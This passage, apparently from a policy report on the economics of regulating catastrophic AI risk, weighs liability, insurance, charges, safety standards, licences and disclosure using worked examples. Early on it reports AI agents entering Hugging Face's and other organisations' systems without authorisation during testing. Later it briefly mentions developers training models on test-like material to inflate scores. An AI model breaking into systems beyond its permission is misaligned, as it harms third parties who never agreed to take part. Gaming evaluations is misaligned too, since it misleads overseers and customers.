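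Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, did sue, filing a complaint in San Francisco on 29 September under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. LASST claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party, so even a complete victory would compensate nobody. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported a California lawsuit over the same incident.

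LASST's complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, and intrusions into Australian government websites. When a public agency has to investigate and repair its systems, taxpayers bear the cost unless the developer pays. Delangue said in his CNN interview that OpenAI was not the only company with such problems. According to the Russian report, Anthropic had reported the results of an internal review it carried out after OpenAI admitted the incident.

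These cases are examples of an externality because the harm fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part in the tests. They also show why the chance of having to pay damages can be low even when everyone knows who caused the harm. A small victim may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble, or may prefer to stay on good terms with a powerful company.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. OpenAI could afford $100 million, which is less than 1 per cent of its projected 2025 revenue of $13 billion, a figure cited by Trout. The limit on assets, which accounts for most of the result in the safeguard example, therefore played no part. A developer could pay for every incident of this size and still have far too little reason to prevent a trillion-dollar one. The incidents also do not give an agency the probability it would need, because nobody has observed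 how often a breach of this kind grows into a disaster.

The incidents can also weaken the case for regulation. OpenAI told CNBC that it had taken a series of actions in response to the Hugging Face attack. If those actions last, analysts cannot attribute their benefits to a new rule.

### How a federal rule described the same failure

Federal agencies have made this argument before about disasters that had not happened. In an interim final rule in the Federal Register (2007), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) required high-risk chemical plants to assess their vulnerability to terrorists and meet security standards. DHS wrote that "due to the economics of externalities" the free market might not give plants adequate incentives to invest in security.

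DHS reasoned that an attack on a plant could do much more damage than its owner would suffer, so a profit-seeking owner would spend less on security than was best for society. It conceded that an attack would hurt the owner too, and that many companies had already spent heavily on security for that reason. It left this spending out of the rule's costs. DHS also argued that spending more than its own interest required would raise a company's costs and put it at a disadvantage to rivals, whereas a common standard would remove the advantage of spending too little.

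An agency could adapt this almost word for word for frontier AI. In both cases, a third party may cause the damage, such as a terrorist who attacks the plant or uses the model to make a weapon. In both cases, the company also controls a precaution that protects strangers.

DHS's evidence was weaker than its reasoning. It estimated that the rule would cost $3.6 billion from 2006 to 2009, assuming it covered 5,000 plants (its best guess in a range of 1,500 to 6,500), and $8.5 billion over ten years. It described the benefits only qualitatively and agreed with a commenter that they were difficult to quantify. To show that the threat was credible, it cited government assessments, congressional testimony, and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which reportedly killed about 3,800 people. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, the rule would have had to cut the ten-year probability of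 a $100 billion disaster by 8.5 percentage points to cover its cost.

Congress had also ordered DHS to issue its rule within six months, so the agency's statement of need did not depend on the economic argument. No AI agency currently has such a mandate. Chemical plants are also easier to assess than AI models, because a plant holds a known quantity of a known poison at a fixed address, and Bhopal had shown what a release could do. An agency that used DHS's 2007 wording for a discretionary AI rule should expect OIRA to ask for more support than DHS gave.

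### Developers would suffer too

The most obvious objection to calling catastrophic risk an externality is that a catastrophe would also ruin the company that caused it. This objection is stronger than advocates of regulation usually acknowledge, because liability is only part of what a company can lose. Trout criticises the standard judgment-proof model for counting only current financial assets and ignoring future profits and everything else the people in charge care about.

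A developer can have more to lose in future profits than in the assets on its balance sheet. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, which Trout calls one of the largest valuations ever for a private technology startup. If a catastrophe were certain to destroy a company worth $300 billion, the safeguard would save its owners $150 million a year, and they would buy it without a law requiring it. The example therefore depends heavily on the $50 billion assumption, and an agency that took that figure from a balance sheet would understate the richest developers' incentive to buy the safeguard.

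But the owners may not lose the company. Investigators may fail to trace the damage to its model, or the government may rescue it because other businesses depend on it. If the owners see only an even chance of losing their $300 billion, the safeguard saves them $75 million on average, and they turn it down.

Even owners with a large stake would refuse some precautions that are worth their cost to society. Suppose the safeguard cost $200 million instead of $100 million and worked equally well. Society would still have a net gain of $300 million a year, but owners with $300 billion at risk would save only $150 million, so they would refuse it. The externality is smaller for these owners, but it remains. For a small developer, it is nearly the whole loss. Trout puts the value of Mistral, a French developer, at about $6 billion. Even if its owners stood to lose all of that, the safeguard would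 be worth only $3 million a year to them.

Some catastrophes would threaten the executives' own lives, which gives them a powerful reason for care, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the harm. An executive who accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying for a very large reward might be making a reasonable personal choice, but he would also be imposing the same risk on everyone else.

An agency should estimate each developer's own expected loss from a catastrophe and compare it with the cost of the specific safeguard the agency wants to require. The externality argument is strongest where the safeguard is expensive or the developer is small.

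### Lawsuits and reputation as deterrents

Existing law already gives developers a reason to be careful, and California has strengthened it through AB 316, a state law that LASST cites, which bars a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. This makes developers more likely to have to pay for harm, but their assets still limit how much they can pay.

The importance of that limit is disputed. Trout tested whether developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He found it very plausible that the liability would bankrupt many of the smaller startups. OpenAI's position was uncertain because it would have depended on investors putting in more money after the disaster. He concluded that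 other distortions, including the race for market share and underinvestment in safety research, probably matter more. Trout works for an AI insurance firm and had earlier presented judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion, which makes his change of mind somewhat more credible.

His result does not apply to the catastrophes at issue here, though. He chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, not because he expected a catastrophe to cost that much. A company with $300 billion in net assets could pay $20 billion, but would leave at least $700 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe unpaid. His figures also date from mid-2025, when several startups' revenues were growing quickly. Further growth would help the startups pay for moderate disasters, but not necessarily for the worst ones.

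Insurance could in principle make developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance, by charging lower premiums to those that install safeguards. It does little of this today. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Even a perfectly priced $20 billion policy on top of $50 billion in assets would raise the safeguard's annual value to the developer only from $25 million to $35 million.

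Concern for reputation deters harm best when the victims are customers. A company whose model keeps giving bad legal advice will lose the law firms that pay for it, and Trout finds much less evidence of distorted incentives for accidents of this kind. Victims who are not customers have no business to withdraw. The company's customers may still leave out of disgust or fear, but they might equally stay if the model works well for them.

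Some of the reputational damage would also fall on other developers. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, and argues that a similar event in AI could devastate the whole industry. If five equal companies together lost $500 billion in value, the one at fault would bear only $100 billion. Developers, unlike the general public, are few enough to bargain with one another, and they might agree on common precautions to protect the industry's reputation. But they would adopt only precautions that saved the industry at least as much profit as they cost, and those profits are only part of what a catastrophe would destroy.

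An agency could look for the effect of lawsuits and reputation by checking which precautions developers took after incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, and whether those precautions stayed in place after public attention faded.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

Externalities can also be benefits, and AI may have very large ones. Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI is similar, developers receive a tiny share of the benefits they create, so they may develop and supply too little AI. A rule that corrected only for the harm could worsen this undersupply.

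Nordhaus's figure is an average for the American economy, and nobody knows whether it fits frontier AI. It is better evidence that there is too little invention. It does not show that people use existing models too little, because much of the uncaptured value goes to customers who already buy a product and pay less than it is worth to them. The figure is still a good reason to be wary of rules that shrink the industry.

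A tax on output would apply to every use of a developer's model, whether or not the developer had installed the safeguard. Installing it would not lower the tax bill, so the developer would still save only $25 million by doing so and would still refuse to spend the $100 million required. The tax could reduce risk only by reducing use. If use fell by 5 per cent and risk fell in proportion, expected harm would drop by $50 million a year, a tenth of the reduction the safeguard would achieve.

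The lost benefits could be much larger. At Nordhaus's average, a developer that earned $1 billion a year from its innovations would create about $45 billion of value, 5 per cent of which is more than $2 billion. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people would give up their least valuable uses first. But even on these assumptions, the tax would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than $50 million of value.

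Requiring the safeguard addresses the risk directly. The model stays on the market and people can keep using it for the same purposes, which preserves most of the uncaptured benefits. The amount of AI and the care taken with it are separate targets, so under Tinbergen's rule they need separate policy instruments. A government that wants more of both can support useful applications and require precautions.

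The objection applies again when the safeguard interferes with useful work. The safeguard's net benefit is $400 million a year, less than 1 per cent of $45 billion. If it delayed a good model for months, or blocked legitimate questions from biologists along with those from would-be poisoners, the lost value could exceed that benefit. An agency choosing between two filters that stop the same number of dangerous requests should also count the harmless requests each one blocks, because the more expensive filter may cost society less overall.

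## Liability, charges and safety standards as remedies for unpaid harm

The developer in the example turns down the $100 million safeguard because it can lose at most $50 billion in a $1 trillion catastrophe. A government could change that decision by making the developer, or someone richer, pay more in damages. It could also charge the developer for the risk every year, require it to insure, or require the safeguard itself. Any of these can work when a company can afford to pay for the harm, but for a catastrophe the choice among them depends on how much courts can collect and what regulators can know.

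### Damages after the event

Liability for accidents comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that either rule leads a solvent company to take the right amount of care, provided the courts set the required level correctly.

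Negligence gives a developer that cannot pay in full a stronger incentive to install the safeguard than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the safeguard halves the developer's expected damages from $50 million a year to $25 million, so it saves $25 million. Under negligence, a developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, assuming the courts accept the safeguard as sufficient care, so it saves the whole $50 million. That is still less than the safeguard costs, but a developer would need only $100 billion in assets for the safeguard to be worth buying, compared with $200 billion under strict liability.

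Negligence has this advantage only if a court can identify the right precaution. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to take precautions that no court could observe, such as following up a strange test result. The developer also pays for the risk that remains after it has been careful, which discourages it from running too many dangerous models. Under negligence, a developer with the safeguard would ignore the remaining $500 million a year of expected harm.

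In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. The law already imposes strict liability on such activities because they can endanger others even when people are careful. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should come first because it "directly addresses the core policy problem". He is replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until administrative regulation arrives.

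Liability has an advantage for a new technology because the government doesn't have to know in advance which precautions work. A developer will look for the cheapest way to prevent harm, including methods no regulator has heard of, but only if it expects to pay for that harm.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

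Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability for frontier AI, because developers know more than regulators about their own models and the cost of changing them. But governments may know more about some parts of the risk, such as which groups are trying to make a biological weapon. A developer whose limited assets already lead it to take too little care will take even less if it underestimates such a threat, and regulation can correct that mistake.

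Developers' limited ability to pay strongly favours regulation, because none could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. The chance that they would escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. Shavell had in mind health and environmental harms that are hard to trace or spread over many victims, and the harm from an attack planned with the help of several AI models could be both.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation, since courts act only after an accident, while a regulator needs a budget every year. This advantage matters most when accidents are rare. But the safeguard's net benefit is $400 million a year, so supervising one developer would have to cost more than that to outweigh the gain.

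Two conditions favor liability and two favor regulation, but an equal count does not make the instruments equally suitable. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows how the conditions trade off. In the model, a regulator cannot tell more dangerous companies from less dangerous ones, so it sets one standard for all of them. Under liability, each company can adjust its care to its own risk, but it takes account of harm only up to the amount it could lose.

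Suppose three developers could each cause a different amount of harm, and the safeguard would cut each one's annual probability by the same 0.0005.

| Harm the developer could cause | Society's net gain from the safeguard | Liability, $50 billion in assets | Liability, $300 billion in assets | Uniform standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | −$50 million | Does not buy | Does not buy | Must buy |
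| $500 billion | $150 million | Does not buy | Buys | Must buy |
| $1 trillion | $400 million | Does not buy | Buys | Must buy |
| Total net gain | | $0 | $550 million | $500 million |

If each developer has $300 billion, liability does slightly better than the standard, because the least dangerous developer skips a safeguard that is not worth its cost. If each has $50 billion, the standard does far better. In this example, the regulator's ignorance costs $50 million a year, while the developers' lack of assets costs $550 million.

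Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally best. A safety standard ensures a minimum level of care, and liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which saves the less dangerous companies some expense. However, if companies have few enough assets or are unlikely enough to be sued, liability adds nothing to what regulation achieves.

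A frontier developer could pay in full for a $5 billion accident but not for a $1 trillion catastrophe. An agency could leave much of the accident risk to liability but would need to rely mainly on other instruments for the catastrophic risk.

### Reaching richer companies

Extending liability to a party with more money and some control over the developer can strengthen it. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and employers already bear it for their employees' accidents. Several AI startups depend on much larger companies for investment and computing power. If a backer with $300 billion shared liability with the developer, the safeguard would save them up to $175 million a year between them, and the backer would have a reason to insist on it.

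Shavell notes that a lender or parent company can stop a dangerous activity by withholding funds. He also warns that vicarious liability raises the cost of litigation and leads companies to spend money assessing their exposure. Some backers might leave the industry instead of supervising it. Even together, a company and its backer would have too little at stake to buy some of the more expensive safeguards that are worth their cost to society.

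A government could instead bar any developer with less than $200 billion in assets. The remaining developers would have enough at stake to buy the $100 million safeguard, but the rule would exclude every smaller company, however useful or safe its models were. Shavell calls minimum asset requirements "somewhat blunt" for this reason.

Criminal penalties do not depend on a company's wealth, so an executive may fear prison even when the company has no assets left to lose. But like damages, these penalties would come after the catastrophe.

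### Insurance

Insurance replaces a small chance of ruinous liability with an annual premium. An insurer that priced the risk in the example accurately would charge 0.1 per cent of the cover each year, before adding its own expenses, and half that once the developer had the safeguard. If the premium is all the developer stands to lose, the discount exceeds the cost of the safeguard only when cover is above $200 billion. If the developer could lose its own $50 billion on top of the insured amount, that threshold falls to $150 billion.

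Few developers would buy this much cover voluntarily, so a government would have to make it compulsory. A developer without the safeguard would pay $1 billion a year for $1 trillion of cover, and $950 million of that would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell makes the same point about someone with $10,000 who considers buying $100,000 of cover.

Compulsory insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to install the safeguard. If the insurer cannot tell whether the safeguard is in place, it charges the same premium either way, so a fully insured developer saves nothing by installing it, and even the original $25 million incentive disappears. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Shavell points out that where insurers cannot observe care, banning liability insurance can work better than requiring it.

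Trout examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. He first looks for failures that insurance could correct, such as a company's inability to pay, then considers whether insurers are likely to correct them. Insurers can inspect a company, adjust its premium, set conditions and refuse claims if the company breaks them. Some also fund safety research. Critics cite cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

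Trout finds that insurance can be particularly effective for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because market pressure is weakest in those cases. Frontier AI fits this description, but he does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear on its own. He proposes mandatory insurance limited to catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few major developers. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover.

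The example shows why a mutual might work. If five developers each pledged their entire $50 billion to it, for a total of $250 billion, one member's safeguard would save the mutual $125 million a year, more than the safeguard costs. The members would have a reason to demand the safeguard of one another, and they know enough about AI to check for it. That makes a mutual more promising than an outside insurer with little experience of the technology. But each company would have to stake everything it has on its rivals' behaviour, and $750 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe would still go unpaid.

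### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for harm that neither they nor insurers could cover. He observes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He wants courts to "pull forward" this expected harm by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. His framework combines these damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's announcement of his February talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

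In the example, the developer cannot pay $950 billion of the harm. Suppose there are 200 near misses for every catastrophe. Courts could recover the missing amount by adding $4.75 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. Since a catastrophe happens once in 1,000 years on average, a near miss happens about once in five, and punitive damages cost the developer an average of $950 million a year. If the safeguard halves the near misses as well, it saves the developer $475 million a year in punitive damages and $25 million in ordinary damages for the catastrophe. The total equals the $500 million that society saves, so the developer buys the safeguard.

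With only 20 near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $47.5 billion, almost everything the developer has. With ten, each would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer could pay. The proposal can therefore work only if many smaller accidents precede a catastrophe.

A court would also have to estimate how close each accident came to a catastrophe. The estimate would not need to be very accurate in this case, because with 200 near misses the developer would still buy the safeguard even if the court set the award at a sixth of the correct amount. But nobody has the data even for a rough estimate, and different courts might be wrong by much more than a factor of six.

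A more serious problem is that a developer might prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a $50 million filter would stop all the small accidents but leave the large risk unchanged. The filter would save the developer $950 million a year in punitive damages, and once it was in place, the safeguard against the catastrophe would again be worth only $25 million to the developer.

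Weil acknowledges this danger in an online reply to a critic. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. The filter fails this test, so courts would award no punitive damages, and the developer would have no new reason to buy either the filter or the safeguard. Weil's condition keeps the remedy from encouraging the wrong precaution, but it also means the remedy can be used in fewer cases.

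The change would need new law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil objects that US law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He is highly confident of this description but calls his recommendations much more controversial.

The proposal does have one large practical advantage. Hugging Face decided that suing OpenAI was not worth its limited resources, but a possible award of several billion dollars would make suing worthwhile for most victims. Then, before any catastrophe and while the developer was still solvent, courts could examine how its precautions had failed.

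### A charge on the risk itself

A regulator could bill the developer each year for the harm it is expected to cause. In the example, the charge would be $1 billion, falling to $500 million once the developer installed the safeguard. The safeguard would cost the developer $100 million and reduce the charge by $500 million.

Shavell explains why a charge can work when liability does not. His example is a company with $100,000 in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The company could pay only a tenth of the damage, but it could easily pay a charge equal to the expected damage, $10,000. Similarly, a developer with $50 billion could pay a charge of $1 billion a year but not damages of $1 trillion. A much smaller developer might have to close, which would be a loss to society if its models did more good than the harm they risked.

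A charge also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. If the safeguard cost $600 million, the developer would pay the extra $500 million in charges instead. That would be the right decision, because the safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevented. The regulator would not need to know the cost of any precaution to get this result.

To set a tax equal to the expected harm, a regulator would need to know the risk. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observed that taxes equal to the damage had rarely proved feasible even for ordinary externalities. Shavell likewise describes such taxes as unusual compared with liability and regulation. A regulator of smoke can at least measure the air and adjust the tax, but a regulator of catastrophic AI risk would have to estimate the expected harm from an event that has never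 happened, and lower that estimate by the right amount when a developer took a precaution.

Some errors would do little harm. If the regulator estimated the annual chance at 1 in 4,000, the safeguard would reduce the charge by $125 million and the developer would still buy it. But if the regulator estimated 1 in 100, the charge would be $10 billion a year, a fifth of the developer's assets, and the developer would pay up to $5 billion for a safeguard worth $500 million. An agency that wanted to use a charge would have to show that it could avoid errors of this size, which it could not do today.

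### Prices, quantities and steep damages

Even if a regulator knew the expected harm, it would probably be unsure what precautions cost. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* considers whether such a regulator should set a price, such as a charge, or a quantity, such as a required level of precaution. With complete information, both give the same result. When costs are uncertain, a price leaves the amount of precaution uncertain, while a quantity fixes the amount but leaves its cost uncertain.

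Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. An official could offer a price per flight and let airlines decide, which would bring in the planes that cost least to divert. But it is better to order the number required, because too few planes might come in response to a price, and that would be a disaster.

The choice depends on two slopes. One is how quickly the benefit of an additional unit of precaution falls as precautions increase, and the other is how quickly the cost of an additional unit rises. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, states the rule: use a price if the benefit slope is flatter than the cost slope, and a quantity if it is steeper. In the standard version, with straight-line slopes, the average advantage of a price is:

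σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here c is the cost slope, b is the benefit slope, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of an additional unit. Suppose the regulator is typically wrong by $10 million per unit, and each additional unit costs $1 million more than the one before. If each additional unit brings $250,000 less benefit than the one before, a price is better than a quantity by $37.5 million on average. If it brings $4 million less, a quantity is better by $150 million on average.

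For climate change, the marginal benefit curve is relatively flat because damage depends on greenhouse gases that build up over many years. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price would produce several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

If an AI catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, cutting its annual probability by 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million whether the developer starts at 10 in 10,000 or at 2 in 10,000. Each further cut has the same benefit, so the marginal benefit curve is flat even though the damage would be sudden and very large. A flat curve favours a price over a quantity limit.

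Thresholds make the slope steep. Security against theft may achieve little until it can stop a capable attacker, and add little beyond that level. A developer that faced a price and stopped just short of the threshold would save a little money but leave most of the danger in place. A required level of security would prevent this. An agency that relied on Weitzman's rule to justify a standard should therefore present evidence of a threshold, not just of an enormous loss.

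Shavell disputes that Weitzman's result favours standards. The result assumes a constant charge per unit, however much harm a company risks. If the charge can rise with the risk, a tax does better. Weitzman compared a single price with a single quantity because he thought a varying schedule of charges would be too complicated to draw up and follow. For frontier AI, a regulator that knew enough to place a sharp increase in the charge at the right threshold would also know enough to write the standard.

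Weitzman also mentions a practical reason to prefer standards. It is very hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, it is easier for an inspector to check that a safeguard is running than to measure the remaining chance of a catastrophe.

### Safety standards and licences

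A safety standard lets the regulator fine a developer before a catastrophe happens, and the developer can pay the fine, whereas nobody could pay the damages from a catastrophe. Suppose the law required the safeguard and imposed a $1 billion fine for operating without it, and inspectors caught one violator in ten each year. The expected fine would be $100 million a year. Together with the $25 million reduction in expected damages, that is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer would comply.

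But to set a safety standard, the regulator must know which precautions work and whether they are worth their cost. The $100 million safeguard is worth requiring only if it cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 1 in 10,000. If the chance was only 1 in 10,000 before the safeguard, halving it would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year, and every developer required to install the safeguard would waste the other $50 million. A developer facing an accurate charge would decline the safeguard and avoid that waste.

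Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments regulate before they have this knowledge by starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and closely supervising how developers comply. They recommend this because they assume that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. The requirements would become more specific as regulators gained expertise.

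Setting principles instead of specific rules reduces the risk that the law will require an obsolete method, which matters in a field where a safeguard may stay effective for only a year or two. But principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. Under a duty to be "safe", a developer could argue that its current precautions were sufficient, and a regulator with limited expertise might not be able to prove otherwise. Once there is good evidence that a particular safeguard works, a rule requiring it is harder to evade than a general duty.

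A licence makes the developer prove its precautions before it releases a model. Because the Circular presumes against controls on entry, an agency would have to justify a licence by comparing it with a standard enforced through later inspections. If inspectors took six months to discover that a model lacked a required safeguard, the delay would add $250 million of expected harm. If one release in ten lacked the safeguard, checking every model in advance would prevent an average of $25 million of expected harm per release. Holding up the nine compliant models could easily cost more than the harm prevented.

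The comparison changes if the regulator cannot undo a release, as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and anyone can keep a copy. If copies without the safeguard remained equally dangerous for ten years, the missing safeguard would add $5 billion of expected harm instead of $250 million. Checking in advance would then prevent an average of $500 million of expected harm per release, enough to justify a considerable delay. An agency would have a much better case for licensing the publication of dangerous models' weights than for licensing services that a developer can correct or switch off.

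## What developers know about risk that others do not

A regulator needs to know how dangerous a model is to set a sensible charge or safety standard, and an insurer needs to know this to set a premium. The developer usually knows more than both, because it has run the tests, seen the odd results and decided which to publish. Disclosure is usually the preferred remedy under Circular A-4 for this kind of information asymmetry.

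Disclosure costs little compared with most safety rules, and it leaves developers free to choose their own precautions. But it can't reveal what nobody knows, and it doesn't protect people who learn of a danger but can do nothing about it.

### Three gaps in knowledge

A hospital that buys a model to answer medical questions may not know how often the model gave dangerous answers in the developer's own tests. It is common for customers to know less than developers in this way. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a company buying an AI tool often cannot find out what data the model was trained on or how the supplier monitors for problems after release.

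Governments and insurers also know less than the developer. Even if they never use the model, they want to know whether it could help someone make a pathogen, so that they can demand precautions or charge for the risk.

Developers also don't fully know the risk themselves, and neither does anyone else, a problem the Circular calls inadequate information. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery program to search for highly toxic molecules. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The program's developer had nothing to disclose until the researchers ran that search.

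AI models are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR, a non-profit that tests them, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. In June, METR also said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. These tests measure how much work a model can do, not how dangerous it is, but testers who cannot tell how capable a model is will struggle to tell what harm it could do.

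An agency should therefore find out what developers privately believe before it proposes a disclosure rule. If a developer's staff put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 while outsiders assume 1 in 100,000, disclosure could change what outsiders do. If the staff are also guessing, the agency would receive documents but still not know the risk.

### How hidden quality drives out good products

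George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how a market can break down when sellers know more than buyers about the faults in what they sell. His example was used cars.

The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose half the models that hospitals can buy are reliable, and half make errors that a hospital notices only after it has paid. A reliable model is worth $10 million a year to a hospital and costs its developer $8 million to supply. An unreliable one is worth $4 million and costs $3 million. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7 million. Developers of reliable models cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Hospitals then realise that only unreliable models are left and pay no more than $4 million. Society loses the net gain of $2 million a year that each reliable model would have produced.

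This information gap can do damage even when a developer stays in the market, because the developer can drop the tests and precautions that made its model reliable if customers were not paying for them.

### When silence gives a seller away

Akerlof's sellers cannot prove that their cars are good. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who can prove quality. They found that such sellers may reveal everything even if no law requires it.

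Suppose four developers have models worth $10 million, $8 million, $6 million and $4 million to a hospital, and each knows its own test results and can prove them at no cost. If all four kept quiet, hospitals would pay the average, $7 million. The developer with the $10 million model can get its full value by publishing, so it does. The other three models are worth $6 million on average, so the developer with the $8 million model publishes as well. The average is then $5 million, so the developer with the $6 million model has a reason to publish too. The last developer gains nothing by staying silent, because hospitals can infer that its model is worth $4 million.

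Economists call this unravelling. It is a serious objection to mandatory disclosure, because requiring developers to publish what they would have published anyway would add paperwork but no information. But the objection depends on several conditions, most of which are doubtful for catastrophic risk.

Developers publish test results only if proving them is cheap enough. If proof costs $1.5 million, the two best developers still publish, but the third stays silent because it would end up with $4.5 million by publishing and $5 million otherwise. If proof costs $2.5 million, only the best developer publishes. For a frontier model, the cost includes outside testers' fees and the value of any secrets that the proof reveals.

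Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Suppose half of all developers have never run the test, and their models are worth $7 million on average. Developers whose results show that their models are worth $10 million or $8 million publish them, and the rest stay silent. Hospitals value a silent developer's model at about $6.3 million, because the developer may simply not have run the test. A developer whose result shows that its model is worth $4 million can therefore stay silent and receive the same valuation as an untested one. It also has little reason to run further tests that might go badly. A law that requires companies to publish their test results without requiring them to test could make this worse, because it gives them another reason not to test.

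Customers must be able to check and understand what they are told. A developer can choose an easy test, or train its model on material that resembles the test. Customers such as hospitals would then need to judge the test as well as the score. OMB acknowledges a version of this difficulty in the 2003 Circular, noting that consumers may expect government to ensure a minimum quality when complex information is costly for them to evaluate, as with medical therapies.

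A warranty can sometimes replace proof. Promising to pay for any damage costs a careful seller less than a careless one, so the promise is some evidence that the seller is careful. The evidence is weak when the damage exceeds what the seller could pay, because a careless seller can then afford to make the same promise. If a developer with $50 billion promises to cover a $1 trillion catastrophe, the promise costs it an average of $50 million a year without the safeguard and $25 million with it. The safeguard lowers that cost by only $25 million a year, compared with $500 million if the developer could pay the full trillion dollars.

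Voluntary disclosure depends most on whether customers care about the information. Sellers reveal good news about a product because buyers will pay more for it, but few customers would pay much more for a model because it is less likely to harm strangers.

### What a fully informed customer would pay

The Circular's preference for informational remedies rests on the assumption that informed people can protect themselves by choosing differently. With AI, they often can. If a law firm learns that an AI supplier stores the firm's client contracts insecurely, it can protect its clients from that danger by switching to another supplier.

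The customers in the safeguard example have much less reason to act. Suppose they would bear 1 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe. The safeguard reduces expected harm by $500 million a year, so it is worth at most $5 million a year to them, even if they know everything the developer knows. The developer saves another $25 million in expected damages, so together they gain at most $30 million from a safeguard that costs $100 million. They would have enough reason to pay for it only if customers bore at least 15 per cent of the harm.

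Even $5 million is an overestimate, because a hospital that switches to a safer supplier remains exposed to the catastrophe its old supplier might cause. A customer gains from switching only to the extent that the switch changes the developer's behaviour, and a single customer is unlikely to have that much influence. Customers would have to act together, so they face a smaller version of the bargaining problem that stops the public from buying the safeguard.

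Informing buyers through labels and ratings does not address harm that occurs without a sale. A model can do damage during training or testing, before anyone has bought it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A developer can also use a dangerous model internally and never sell it.

The Circular presumes against quality standards where disclosure "to buyers or users" would be enough, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be neither. An agency could therefore fully accept OMB's preference for disclosure where a model's faults hurt the people who chose it, and still reject disclosure to customers as a remedy for catastrophic risk.

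### How much developers disclose

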